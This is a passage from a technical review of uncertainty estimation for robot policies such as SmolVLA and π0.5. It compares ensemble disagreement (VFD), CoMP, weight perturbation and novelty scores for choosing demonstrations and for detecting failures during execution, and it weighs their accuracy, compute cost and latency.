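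Most of the gain on LIBERO-Long came from choosing tasks. With SmolVLA, choosing tasks by VFD instead of uniformly added 11.1 points. Within the selected tasks, choosing starts by VFD instead of at random added 3.4 points. This agrees with the weak within-task rankings in the replication.

Push-T is better evidence about situations because it has only one task, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, so SAVE can choose only the starts. These vary much more than LIBERO's. VFD beat GU in nine of ten runs with different seeds. It also beat visual diversity by 8 points, so the benefit does not come merely from collecting varied scenes. The policy was small and trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether large pretrained policies would show the same effect.

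The researchers collected 150 demonstrations on a real arm for three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and putting a Lego brick into a drawer. Average success, with partial credit for completed steps, was 47 percent with VFD and 39 percent with random choice. GU and visual diversity both did worse than random choice. With 30 rollouts per evaluation, a success rate near 45 percent has a standard error of up to 9 points, so VFD's 8-point advantage is encouraging but uncertain.

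### Where the replication fell short

Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment with the same number of requests and training steps. The table compares success after the final round, so its figures differ slightly from the three-round averages above.

| Selection | Original | Replication | New demonstrations among 75 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.6% | 54.7% | 46 |
| GU | 64.0% | 64.4% | 63 |
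| VFD | 67.1% | 61.9% | 69 |
| KV-CTX | – | 65.7% | 75 |
| KV-DEC | – | 61.8% | 75 |

Random choice and GU performed almost exactly as in the original, but VFD's gain over random fell from 12.5 to 7.2 points. Keller and colleagues think differences between training runs may explain the smaller gain. The drop is about twice its standard error, which is not decisive with three seeds on each side.

Tuning may have contributed to VFD's reported gain over random choice. For each score, Römer and colleagues tried five temperatures on the same benchmark and reported the one with the highest final success. VFD reached 67.1 percent at $\tau=2.5$, compared with 59.2 percent at $\tau=1$. The highest of five noisy results tends to be too high, and random choice doesn't benefit from this because it has no temperature to tune. The replication fixed $\tau$ at 2.5 in advance, so its estimate of VFD's gain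 is probably less biased.

A larger concern is that both studies allowed a method to request demonstrations that the policy already had, including those of the three tasks from its original training. Random choice used 29 of its 75 requests this way and VFD used only 6 (last column of the table). Some of VFD's advantage therefore came from avoiding data that the engineers could have excluded with a list of what the policy already had.

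A rough comparison at equal numbers of new demonstrations suggests how much this matters. If VFD's new demonstrations arrived at a steady rate, it had about 46 after ten rounds, as many as random choice had after fifteen. Success at those points was 56.7 percent for VFD and 54.7 percent for random choice. That 2-point gap is well within the variation between seeds, and random choice may have benefited from its five extra rounds of training. A run that chose at random among only unseen demonstrations would be a better test.

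Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used a related design to test CoMP, their method for carrying uncertainty about the last layer's weights through the flow. They chose between 25 and 250 LIBERO-Long demonstrations all at once, fine-tuned SmolVLA once on each selection, and repeated this for five independently trained policies. The better version of CoMP gained an average of 3.5 points over random choice, with a standard deviation of 2.1, which was more than VFD gained with two trained policies. It needed about 78 demonstrations to reach 90 percent of the success that random choice achieved with 250.

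This gain is not directly comparable with the 7 to 13 points from SAVE, because it is an average over all budgets. The pool contained only 379 demonstrations, so any two selections of 250 share at least 121, which limits how much better one can be than the other. Scoring was also not repeated after new data arrived.

In this experiment, the choice of features mattered more than the formula. With the original last-layer features, every Laplace-based estimator did about as well as random choice, and CoMP's average gain was zero. When the researchers added the policy's embeddings of the images, the instruction and the robot's state, several estimators came within one standard deviation of CoMP. CoMP was more stable, however. With the same policy and available demonstrations, its gain stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points as the number of solver steps used for scoring rose from 10 to 50, while BayesDiff's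 gain fell from 2.7 to −2.9.

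## Whether disagreement detects failures during execution

A score computed from the first image cannot detect a cup slipping out of the gripper halfway through a task, but a monitor that keeps scoring new observations might. Several groups have tested such monitors on current policies. Disagreement between two trained policies reached balanced accuracies from 0.64 to 0.83, higher than the alternatives in each test. It outperformed novelty scores because it raised fewer false alarms. On average it detected slightly fewer failures than they did, and its alarms often came late.

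### How the tests work

The program computes a score each time the policy processes a new observation. Some groups average or sum the scores from the last few decisions because isolated spikes are common. When Römer and colleagues (2025) used single decisions, their detectors flagged most successful rollouts. To set a conformal threshold, researchers collect 10 to 50 successful rollouts under familiar conditions. They then run the policy under new conditions, flag each rollout when its score first exceeds the threshold, and count the failures caught and the successes flagged by mistake.

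Ten successes are very few for setting a threshold. Even if the threshold is the highest score in all ten, a new success under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 (9 percent) chance of exceeding it.

The table lists the tests of scores that compare or vary a policy's weights.

| Score | Tested by | Policy | New in the test | Test rollouts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Römer and colleagues (2026) | Small flow-matching policy on Push-T | Nothing | 200 | 0.64 |
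| VFD | Römer and colleagues (2026) | SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus | Camera, lighting, background, layout, image noise or arm position | 1,800 | 0.79 |
| VFD | Römer and colleagues (2026) | SmolVLA on a real arm | Background objects | 152 | 0.73 |
| VFD | Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | Small transformer policies on robomimic | Starting positions | 1,050 | 0.83 |
| CoMP | Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | Small transformer policies on robomimic | Starting positions | 1,050 | 0.77 |
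| CoMP | Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | π0.5 on LIBERO-90 | Tasks | 450 | 0.79 |
| Low-rank perturbation | Lee and Har | π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO | Object positions, surroundings or object appearance | 6,000 | 0.76 |
| Low-rank perturbation | Lee and Har | π0.5 on a real arm | A black cup instead of a green one | 50 | 0.83 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks, the thresholds and the share of failures all differ.

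All of these figures may also be somewhat too high. A failed rollout usually runs until the time limit, so its score has more chances to reach a high value. Suppose the score is an independent random number at every decision, and that successes take 20 decisions and failures 40. For one success and one failure, the highest of the 60 numbers is equally likely to occur at any decision, so the failure has the higher maximum with probability 40/60. The AUROC is then 0.67, although the score contains no information. Real scores change more slowly than independent random numbers, which weakens the effect. It also affects comparisons between scores on the same rollouts less than it affects the absolute figures.

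### Two trained policies

Römer and colleagues (2026) tested VFD with the acting policy and one separately trained partner. On Push-T, the test conditions matched the training conditions, but the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80 percent of rollouts. On LIBERO-Plus, SmolVLA's success rate was 79 percent in unchanged scenes and between 34 and 64 percent under six kinds of change. They left out a seventh kind, reworded instructions, because the policy almost always failed when instructions were reworded. On the real arm, they added unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan to the background of three tasks.

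VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72 percent over the three settings, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative, the novelty score logpZO. VFD left 81 percent of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58 percent for logpZO and 54 percent for RND-OE, a novelty score based on random network distillation. However, VFD caught fewer failures, about 63 percent compared with about 70 percent for the two novelty scores.

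These averages conceal a large difference between the settings. On Push-T, all three scores flagged between 11 and 14 percent of successes, close to the 10 percent that the threshold was meant to allow. The novelty scores raised most of their false alarms after the scene had changed:

| Score | LIBERO-Plus: failures caught | LIBERO-Plus: successes flagged | Real arm: failures caught | Real arm: successes flagged |
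|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 92% | 34% | 60% | 13% |
| logpZO | 99% | 63% | 90% | 51% |
| RND-OE | 99% | 65% | 98% | 60% |
| ACE | 75% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| STAC | 65% | 25% | 4% | 17% |

VFD also raised false alarms when conditions were new but harmless. Its false-alarm rate on LIBERO-Plus was more than three times the intended 10 percent, and it reached 46 percent when the camera had moved. In those rollouts, ACE, the entropy of a single policy's samples, was about as accurate as VFD.

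Whether VFD or logpZO is more useful depends on how often the policy fails. The policy on the real arm succeeded in 56 percent of rollouts. In 100 such rollouts, VFD would catch about 26 of the 44 failures and raise 7 false alarms, while logpZO would catch 40 and raise 29. If the policy succeeded 95 percent of the time, then at the same rates VFD would catch 3 of the 5 failures in 100 rollouts and raise 12 false alarms. logpZO would catch 4 or 5 but interrupt 48 successful rollouts, so few operators would keep it on.

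VFD caught only 38 percent of the failures on Push-T. In the rest, the two policies never disagreed enough to raise an alarm, which could happen if they made the same errors or if the failures depended on chance. On the real arm, VFD caught 86 percent of failures when the robot put a bowl on a plate, but only 30 percent when it had to pull a Lego brick off a base plate, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. logpZO caught 72 percent of failures on the Lego task. Pulling off a brick requires a precise grip, and two policies could easily choose the same slightly wrong grip.

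Across all the real-arm tests, VFD's balanced accuracy was only slightly higher than logpZO's, at 0.73 versus 0.70. The published uncertainty of 0.01 covers only the choice of calibration rollouts. With 67 failures and 85 successes in the test, the standard error of VFD's score is closer to 0.035. The evidence from LIBERO-Plus is much stronger.

### An independent check on small policies

Some of the best evidence for trained ensembles comes from Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, who developed a competing method, CoMP, that estimates uncertainty without a second policy. They included pairs of trained policies only as a reference. On three robomimic tasks, they moved the gripper's starting position, and on two of the tasks also the target object, by up to about 20 centimeters. They computed all the scores on the same recorded rollouts.

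The estimators that used two trained policies had the highest balanced accuracies, 0.831 for VFD and 0.825 for DECU, which compares the two policies' velocities at one late step of generation. The best single-policy estimator reached 0.775, and the better version of CoMP reached 0.773. The gap was widest on the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, where VFD with two trained policies reached 0.82 and CoMP reached 0.74.

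DECU's result suggests that training a second policy mattered more than the choice of formula. DECU predicted task success much less well than VFD in the LIBERO-Long tests by Römer and colleagues, but almost as well with two trained policies on robomimic. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues applied both formulas to weights drawn from a last-layer Laplace approximation, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.75 and 0.78. Even an ensemble of 225 draws reached only 0.772, well below two trained policies, probably because its members share every layer except the last and so represent the scene in the same way.

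The comparison is limited to small policies, with 29 million parameters each, about a twentieth of SmolVLA's size. The researchers also trained them separately for each task, whereas the members of a large ensemble usually start from one pretrained checkpoint. The published error bars reflect only repeated sampling from the same trained policies, so they do not show how much the result would change with new training runs.

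The same group tested π0.5 on nine LIBERO-90 tasks that were absent from its fine-tuning data, choosing tasks on which it succeeded between 30 and 70 percent of the time. CoMP had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.794, followed by GU, which measures the variance of the finished actions, at 0.770. The researchers did not train a second π0.5, so they could not test whether CoMP would beat a real ensemble of large policies.

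The choice of features also affected the ranking on LIBERO-90. Adding the policy's image and language embeddings raised CoMP's balanced accuracy from 0.783 to 0.794, but lowered that of VFD with Laplace draws from 0.757 to 0.613. On robomimic, the same change had almost no effect on VFD. The extra features had made several scores more responsive to vague instructions, but they can also make a score respond to irrelevant details of a scene.

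### Random changes to the weights

Römer and colleagues (2026) compared a trained partner with a randomly perturbed copy of the acting policy. On the real arm, using the version of VFD that needs the least compute, the trained partner gave a balanced accuracy of 0.70 and the perturbed copy 0.68. They chose the noise strength from a grid, apparently using the same rollouts, so the 0.68 may be too high. When they perturbed only the part of the policy that generates actions, balanced accuracy was at most 0.62. The useful disagreement therefore seems to come largely from how the policy represents the scene, which supports Lee and Har's decision to perturb π0.5's vision-language backbone.

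Lee and Har ran the largest of these tests, with 500 rollouts in each of 12 LIBERO-PRO suites. Their low-rank perturbation method had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.843 for ACE, 0.814 for the variance of actions sampled from the unperturbed policy, and 0.736 for random network distillation.

The comparison with sampling variance is the cleanest because both scores are the variance of five action chunks. Sampling varies the starting noise and keeps the weights fixed, while perturbation varies the weights and keeps the noise fixed. Perturbation had the higher AUROC in all 12 suites, which is good evidence that varying the weights adds information. Once the researchers had set alarm thresholds, however, sampling had the higher balanced accuracy in four of the 12 suites.

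Perturbation's lead over ACE is weaker than the averages suggest, since each score did better on six suites. Most of the difference comes from one suite, in which the researchers moved the objects in LIBERO-Object. On that suite, perturbation reached only 0.640 and ACE 0.428, which is worse than chance. Without this suite, the averages are 0.886 for perturbation and 0.880 for ACE. ACE did better on three of the four suites with changed surroundings.

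The low score of 0.640 is not typical of suites with moved objects, since the other three scored between 0.852 and 0.961. In the difficult suite, π0.5 succeeded in 21 percent of rollouts. One possible explanation for the low score is that the policy reached for the objects' old positions so consistently that small weight changes made no difference. Disagreement can still detect memorized behavior, as in an example from another suite where the disagreement score passed the threshold before the robot placed a bowl where the plate used to be.

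Another problem is that the method needs failed rollouts for tuning, though not for setting its alarm threshold. Lee and Har chose the perturbation strength by its AUROC on ordinary LIBERO-10 rollouts, about 5 percent of which had failed. They kept this strength for all 12 shifted suites, so the LIBERO-PRO results are a fair test of whether it carries over to new conditions in the same simulator.

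It did not carry over to the real robot. The best strength for π0.5 in simulation was 0.6. On the real arm, the researchers tried five lower strengths on 20 successes and 10 failures with the familiar green cup:

| Perturbation strength | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

At half the value used in simulation, detection was already worse than chance. An engineer who copied the published value to a new robot could get a monitor that rates successes as riskier than failures, and would need recorded failures to notice.

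With the strength set to 0.1, Lee and Har ran 50 rollouts with a black cup, 20 of which failed. Random network distillation had the highest AUROC at 0.948, followed by perturbation at 0.862, sampling at 0.803, and ACE at 0.716. With so few rollouts, an AUROC of 0.862 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

### FIPER, FAIL-Detect and the missing baselines

Neither FIPER nor FAIL-Detect measures disagreement between predictions made with different weights, and neither paper includes an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout as a baseline. Römer and colleagues (2025) compared FIPER, which flags a failure only when both novelty and entropy are high, with four other detectors on three simulated and two real tasks. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores within FAIL-Detect. Their results show which alternatives to disagreement work well, but not whether these methods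 work better than disagreement.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for ACE alone and 0.69 for logpZO, the best baseline. Adding the novelty condition to ACE helped mainly in one real task, pushing a chair to a target, where it raised balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96. In the other four tasks, it raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.03.

The type of threshold changed FIPER's behavior about as much as the choice of score did:

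| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Conformal band over the rollout | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The first two rows have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but would suit different robots. For each method, the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across the five test environments, which probably inflates all the reported results somewhat. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.73 with the constant threshold that the later studies of VFD, CoMP and low-rank perturbation use.

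Xu and colleagues found that scores learned from successful data were mostly more accurate than scores computed directly from the actions, and that their own logpZO did best. In some of the tests, a real robot had to fold a towel while a person pulled on it, or start with the towel crumpled and an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In the later comparisons by other researchers, logpZO performed slightly better than RND-OE on average but worse than FIPER and VFD.

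Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because they considered them computationally expensive. Römer and colleagues left them out citing an earlier finding that random network distillation outperforms both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Their later results contradict this finding for ensembles of robot policies, since VFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 and RND-OE had 0.62.

No comparable correction exists for dropout, because none of the studies of VFD, low-rank perturbation, CoMP, FIPER or FAIL-Detect tested it. Lee and Har explain why dropout is hard to apply to pretrained policies that learned without it. Hung and colleagues found that success fell as dropout uncertainty rose, but they used a much smaller recurrent policy. A practical direct test would be to train small robomimic policies with dropout from the start and compare the dropout score with the score from two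 trained policies on the same rollouts.

### Why novelty scores win some tests and lose others

Random network distillation was the best failure detector on Lee and Har's real arm, but it flagged 60 percent of successful runs on the arm used by Römer and colleagues. Such differences arise partly from how the test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

The balanced accuracy of a detector that flags every changed scene and nothing else depends on the policy and the test. If 90 of 100 unchanged rollouts and 20 of 100 changed ones succeed, the detector catches 80 of the 90 failures and leaves 90 of the 110 successes unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 85 percent. If 60 of the changed rollouts succeed instead, the same detector's balanced accuracy falls to 70 percent. If the test contains only changed scenes, it is 50 percent. FIPER's tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which helps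 novelty scores. LIBERO-Plus contained only changed scenes, and SmolVLA succeeded in about half of them.

This does not explain the result with the black cup. All 50 test rollouts used that cup, so a score that responded only to its color would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Random network distillation reached 0.948, so it must have detected something else that differed between successful and failed rollouts. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely related to failure in a constrained setup with a single task. But Römer and colleagues also trained a separate novelty detector for each of their three real tasks, and those detectors still raised many false alarms.

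A more likely reason is that the two groups applied the method to different parts of the policy. Römer and colleagues used the keys and values that a middle layer of the vision-language backbone computes for all the image and text tokens. A pan in the background changes these even if it has no effect on the robot's actions. Lee and Har used the last layer's representation of the action tokens, averaged over the chunk. This representation may have lost much of the information about irrelevant scenery, but an odd position of the gripper relative to the cup would still affect it. Lee and Har also trained their detector on the policy's own successful rollouts, while Römer and colleagues trained theirs on the demonstrations.

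The timing of the alarms fits this explanation. For the failures each score caught, the table gives the average time of the first alarm as a share of either the longest rollout's length or the rollout's own length.

| Test | Disagreement score | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 32% (VFD) | 11% |
| Real arm with new background objects | 51% (VFD) | 16% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 56% (low-rank perturbation) | 68% |
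| Real arm with a black cup | 51% (low-rank perturbation) | 60% |

In the tests by Römer and colleagues, novelty alarms came soon after the start, as one would expect if the unfamiliar scene triggered them. In Lee and Har's tests, they came after the middle of the rollout, when the robot may already have been in an unusual position. To confirm this explanation for the difference in timing, researchers would have to apply random network distillation to both layers of one policy and compare the alarms on the same rollouts.

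Even with Lee and Har's version, the AUROC of random network distillation ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 across the LIBERO-PRO suites. The highest value came from a suite in which only 11 of 500 rollouts failed, so it is less certain than one would expect from 500 rollouts.

ACE scores can also be hard to compare. Römer and colleagues (2026) replaced FIPER's fixed cell width with one equal to 3 percent of the current samples' range, which worked better in their experiments. With this rule, samples spread evenly over 1 millimeter get the same entropy as samples spread evenly over 10 centimeters. ACE caught only 22 percent of failures on their real arm, and the change in cell width could be one reason the other studies found ACE more useful.

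### How early the alarms come

Most disagreement alarms come between a third and just over halfway through a rollout. VFD's average was 41 percent on Push-T, and CoMP's was 33 percent on robomimic and 47 percent on LIBERO-90. Römer and colleagues ran the policy on a real arm at 15 steps per second. At that rate, an alarm 51 percent of the way through a 500-step rollout would come after about 17 seconds.

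Rewarding early alarms can change the ranking. On that arm, VFD left 87 percent of successes unflagged and caught 60 percent of failures. With an average alarm time of 51 percent, each caught failure counts as 0.49 of a detection, so the timestep-wise accuracy is

$$\frac{0.87+0.60\times 0.49}{2}\approx 0.58.$$

Both novelty scores did better, with 0.64 for logpZO and 0.61 for RND-OE, despite their many false alarms. Averaged over all three settings, VFD leads logpZO by 8 points in balanced accuracy but by only about 1 point in timestep-wise accuracy.

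That measure may overrate the novelty scores, because an alarm triggered by a bowl of fruit at the first step counts as an early detection if the robot later drops the brick for an unrelated reason. Flagging every rollout at the first step scores 0.5, but flagging only those with unfamiliar scenes can score considerably higher if many of them happen to fail.

Averaging over recent decisions also delays alarms. In simulation, Lee and Har average over five decisions of ten actions each. After a sudden rise in disagreement, their score therefore takes four more decisions, or 40 actions, to reach the new level. If the rise is very large, the score can pass the alarm threshold sooner.

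These times do not measure how much warning an operator would get. A robot that drops a cup after 5 seconds may keep moving its empty gripper until the 30-second time limit. An alarm at 12 seconds then counts as a detection at 40 percent of the rollout, although it came 7 seconds after the drop. Lee and Har show three rollouts in which the alarm preceded the failure, but they selected these as examples. To measure warning time, researchers would need to mark in each recording when the robot made the mistake it did not recover from, and report how many alarms came before it.

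## What each estimate costs to train, store and run

An uncertainty estimate can require training additional policies, updating them whenever the acting policy changes, storing them, and computing a score at each decision. An alarm can reach the operator only after the score is computed, so slow scoring delays it. A method that needs less time or storage for one of these steps can need more for another.

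### Training a second policy and keeping it current

Only one policy in an ensemble of $M$ controls the robot, but each of the other $M-1$ takes just as much training. For SmolVLA, Keller and colleagues estimate that training a second policy takes about 4 GPU-hours (four hours on one GPU) and is done only once.

If the acting policy later trains on new demonstrations, the second policy has to train on them too. Otherwise the two would keep disagreeing about a new task because only one of them had trained on it. The table shows how many GPU-minutes this extra training adds in each round of five requested demonstrations, and how many it takes to score 500 starting situations once.

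| Score | Trained policies | Added per round | Scoring 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 43.8 | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 44.6 | 13.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| KV-CTX | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

VFD took 43.8 minutes per round: 34.8 to fine-tune the second policy and 9.0 to score the candidates. Fine-tuning the acting policy took about 37 minutes, so VFD roughly doubled the computation. Including the initial 4 hours, VFD added about 15 GPU-hours over 15 rounds, compared with 15 GPU-minutes for the kernel head KV-CTX. A larger policy would widen this gap because its second copy would take longer to train.

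A kernel head also needs an update after each round. The program passes the demonstrations through the new policy and factors the similarity matrix again. The work of factoring grows with the cube of the number of embeddings. With about 1,500 embeddings, it takes well under a second. Monitoring whole rollouts required about 10,000 embeddings, and so roughly 300 times the work, which Keller and colleagues still found practical on a GPU.

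Reports conflict on how long the last-layer Laplace approximation takes to fit. In their 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues needed about 5 hours to fit it to one SmolVLA checkpoint, while fine-tuning a second ensemble member took 30 minutes on the same type of GPU. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues fitted it to small robomimic policies in under half a minute, while training one such policy took 8 to 49 minutes. For a linear last layer, the curvature depends only on the features, so fitting needs only one pass of the training data through the frozen policy. The 5 hours therefore probably reflect the software and the amount of data more than the method.

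With any score, a new policy also needs a new alarm threshold, and calibrating it takes robot time. Römer and colleagues used ten successful rollouts for each of three real tasks. At 15 steps per second and 160 to 500 steps per rollout, those 30 rollouts take 5 to 17 minutes of motion, not counting resets and failed attempts.

### Memory

A second SmolVLA takes up 1.2 GB. The Laplace posterior that CoMP uses instead takes up 75 MB, a sixteenth as much. A desktop GPU can hold either, but π0.5 is much larger. The estimator that used the least memory when Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues ran several on π0.5 still peaked at 7.7 GB. Most of that is presumably the policy itself, so adding a second trained π0.5 could bring the total to about 15 GB.

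A method that needs little storage can still use a lot of memory while it runs. For a chunk of $D$ numbers, the better version of CoMP passes $2D+1$ nearby chunks through the action-generating part of the policy at every solver step. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions of 7 numbers each, so $D=350$ and the batch contains 701 chunks. Peak memory was 4.6 GB. The estimators that used the least memory needed 1.3 GB on the same policy, so adding a second 1.2 GB policy should bring the total to only about 2.5 GB.

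Low-rank perturbation, the method of Lee and Har, adds little memory. For one of π0.5's large matrices, the factors of all four variants together take about 9 MB at two bytes per number, compared with 67 MB for the matrix itself. The saving disappears if the program builds each perturbed matrix in full.

Ensemble members could also share a backbone. SmolVLA has about 460 million parameters in its vision-language backbone and 97 million in the part that generates actions, so each additional member would add 97 million parameters instead of 558 million. Sharing may not be worth the savings, since the useful disagreement seems to come largely from the backbone.

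### How the delay grows

Let $b$ be the time for one pass through the backbone, $v$ the time for one evaluation of the velocity field, and $N$ the number of solver steps. One decision takes $b+Nv$. Römer and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds for $b$ and 14 for $v$ with SmolVLA on an RTX 5090. With ten steps this gives 165 milliseconds, close to the 170 they measured for the whole decision.

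The next table applies these values to five predictions that the GPU computes one after another. The times are calculated rather than measured, and the dropout rows assume a policy of SmolVLA's size trained with dropout.

| Source of the predictions | Time | With five | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ trained policies, finished actions | $M(b+Nv)$ | 825 ms | 2.8 billion |
| $K$ dropout passes through the whole network | $K(b+Nv)$ | 825 ms | 0.56 billion |
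| $K$ dropout passes after a shared backbone | $b+KNv$ | 725 ms | 0.56 billion |
| $M$ trained action parts on a shared backbone | $b+MNv$ | 725 ms | 0.95 billion |
| $M$ trained policies, velocities at one point | $b+Nv+(M-1)(b+v)$ | 321 ms | 2.8 billion |

Sharing the backbone saves a lot of memory but little time, because the ten velocity evaluations take 140 of the 165 milliseconds. Comparing velocities saves much more time because the other members don't generate their own chunks. Lee and Har compare finished actions from five variants whose backbones differ, so their method scales like the second row.

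The full version of VFD is slower than the last row suggests, because it takes $M^2N$ velocity evaluations, or 160 for four members and ten steps. The shorter version for monitoring takes $10+3\times4=22$ evaluations with four members and four comparison points.

Some of these passes can run in parallel. Dropout passes use the same stored weights, so a GPU can process them as one batch with a different random mask for each pass. It can also batch chunks that one policy generates from different noise. In the timings by Römer and colleagues, generating eight chunks instead of one seems to have added only about 8 milliseconds. Solver steps have to run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended.

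Members with different weights do not depend on each other's results, but on a single GPU they largely compete for the same hardware. Three partners took about three times as long as one. A partner with its own GPU could process the images at the same time as the acting policy, then evaluate its velocity at $s=0.8$ while the acting policy completes its last two steps. The added delay could then be close to zero.

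### A new action chunk every 300 milliseconds

Suppose a robot has one GPU and needs a new action chunk every 300 milliseconds. SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to generate the chunk, which leaves 130 milliseconds to compute the score. The accuracies come from Römer and colleagues' test of failure detection on a real robot arm. The fourth column is the base time plus the added time.

| Version of VFD | Balanced accuracy | Added | Total | Time left |
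|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies, 4 comparison points, 8 chunks | 0.78 | 251 ms | 421 ms | −121 ms |
| Two policies, 4 points, 8 chunks | 0.73 | 89 ms | 259 ms | 41 ms |
| Two policies, 1 point, 8 chunks | 0.72 | 49 ms | 219 ms | 81 ms |
| Two policies, 1 point, 1 chunk | 0.70 | 32 ms | 202 ms | 98 ms |
| One policy and a perturbed copy, 1 point, 1 chunk | 0.68 | 29 ms | 199 ms | 101 ms |

With four policies, the program misses the deadline. If it scored every decision, it would fall another 121 milliseconds behind each time, or 1.2 seconds after ten decisions. It could score every second decision instead. Two chunks and one score take $2\times170+251=591$ milliseconds, which just fits into 600, but the second chunk would arrive 291 milliseconds after its camera image instead of 170.

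A version of the four-policy score that needs less computation might almost fit within the time limit. Römer and colleagues found that four policies detected failures no worse when they compared velocities only at $s=0.8$. Based on the two-policy timings, each of the three partner policies would then add about 41 milliseconds, and the larger batch would add about 8 once. Together they would add about 131 milliseconds, bringing the decision time to 301 milliseconds.

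Two policies fit in every version, but with four comparison points the margin is only 41 milliseconds. The measured times are averages over 60 repetitions, so an occasional slow decision could use up that margin, as could the time needed to read the cameras. The single-point version with eight chunks is 0.01 less accurate but doubles the margin, so it is probably the better choice for this robot.

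Weight perturbation saves almost no time compared with the smallest two-policy version, because the perturbed copy needs its own backbone pass, but it doesn't require training a second policy. Perturbing only the action-generating part would avoid the extra backbone pass and add about 14 milliseconds, but its balanced accuracy was at most 0.62.

The accuracy differences are less certain than the times. They come from 152 rollouts, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance, and even the gain of 0.05 from adding two policies is tentative.

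VFD's alarms on the real arm came many seconds into a rollout, so a delay of 29 or 251 milliseconds in receiving the score hardly matters. The computer does have to keep up with the robot, but the arm executed 15 actions at 15 per second before the next decision, which left a full second, enough time to run even four policies.

### Why another study measured more than a second

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues report much longer times on an A100 GPU. DEUA, one of their baselines, adds a little noise to the finished chunk and compares velocities at the noisy chunk. CoMP has two versions, "unscented" and "extended".

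| Estimator | π0.5, time | π0.5, memory | SmolVLA, time | SmolVLA, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEUA | 0.50 s | 7.7 GB | 0.54 s | 1.3 GB |
| DECU | 0.53 s | 7.7 GB | 0.59 s | 1.3 GB |
| BayesDiff | 0.91 s | 7.8 GB | 0.98 s | 1.4 GB |
| GU | 0.94 s | 7.9 GB | 0.99 s | 1.3 GB |
| VFD | 1.80 s | 10.5 GB | 1.11 s | 1.9 GB |
| CoMP, unscented | 1.85 s | 10.8 GB | 3.38 s | 4.6 GB |
| CoMP, extended | 2.13 s | 8.3 GB | 10.98 s | 1.9 GB |

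VFD's times can be compared fairly on SmolVLA, using whole decisions. A decision took 1.11 seconds in these measurements, compared with 0.26 seconds on the RTX 5090 for the two-policy version with four comparison points. The GPU and software probably account for much of the gap. DEUA requires little beyond generating one chunk, yet it took 0.54 seconds in these measurements, about three times as long as the entire base decision on the RTX 5090. Scaling VFD's 0.26 seconds by the same factor gives about 0.8 seconds, much closer to 1.11.

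The extra weight draws should add less computation than their number suggests. They differ only in the last layer, so the program can compute everything before that layer once and reuse it for every draw, whereas a trained partner needs its own backbone pass. The remaining gap more plausibly comes from the amount of comparison. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compare velocities at 11 flow times instead of four. They also generate several candidate chunks for VFD but only one for the other estimators, which would explain VFD's higher memory use. Running both versions on the same GPU would show how much each difference contributes.

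Keller and colleagues took 38.8 minutes for 500 situations, or 4.7 seconds each, which is longer still for the same type of policy. They measured the run time of whole jobs on RTX 3090 and A100 GPUs, using the version of VFD that follows both policies' paths. During data collection, they followed only one path, and scoring the 379 candidates took 9.0 minutes, or 1.4 seconds each.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that real-time uncertainty estimation for robot policies remains an open problem. The timings by Römer and colleagues contradict this for SmolVLA. The problem may remain open for larger policies, and low-rank perturbation might not solve it. If one π0.5 decision takes close to 0.5 seconds, as the fastest estimator does, running five variants in sequence would take about 2.5 seconds on that GPU.

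### When the cost matters

Demonstrations are chosen before the robot moves, so a delay of seconds is harmless. At 3.38 seconds each, the unscented version of CoMP can score a pool of 379 demonstrations in 21 minutes, and the slower extended version would need 70. VFD adds 43.8 GPU-minutes per round, or about 9 for each requested demonstration. That is easy to accept if a person has to set up and record each one, and a GPU can do the work overnight. But KV-CTX selected demonstrations about as well with a fraction of the compute, so a manageable compute load alone is no reason to prefer the ensemble.

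CoMP takes too long per decision to use during execution on the 300-millisecond robot or the real arm, which decides once per second. If the arm waited for a score at each of the roughly 33 decisions in a 500-step rollout, 33 seconds of motion would require nearly two minutes of computing. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues consider slow scoring justified when missing a failure would do more harm than deciding slowly. This makes sense for a robot that can safely hold still between motions, but not when a cup is already slipping.

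A second GPU could compute CoMP scores in the background while the arm keeps moving. Each score takes 3.38 seconds, so the GPU could score every fourth decision. If a problem first appeared just after a scored image, it could be up to 4 seconds before the next image was scored, and computing that score would take another 3.4 seconds.

An engineer who receives a finished policy without its training data cannot train a matching policy to form an ensemble. A kernel head or Laplace approximation also needs that data. Weight perturbation needs only the policy's weights and some rollouts for choosing the perturbation strength and alarm threshold.
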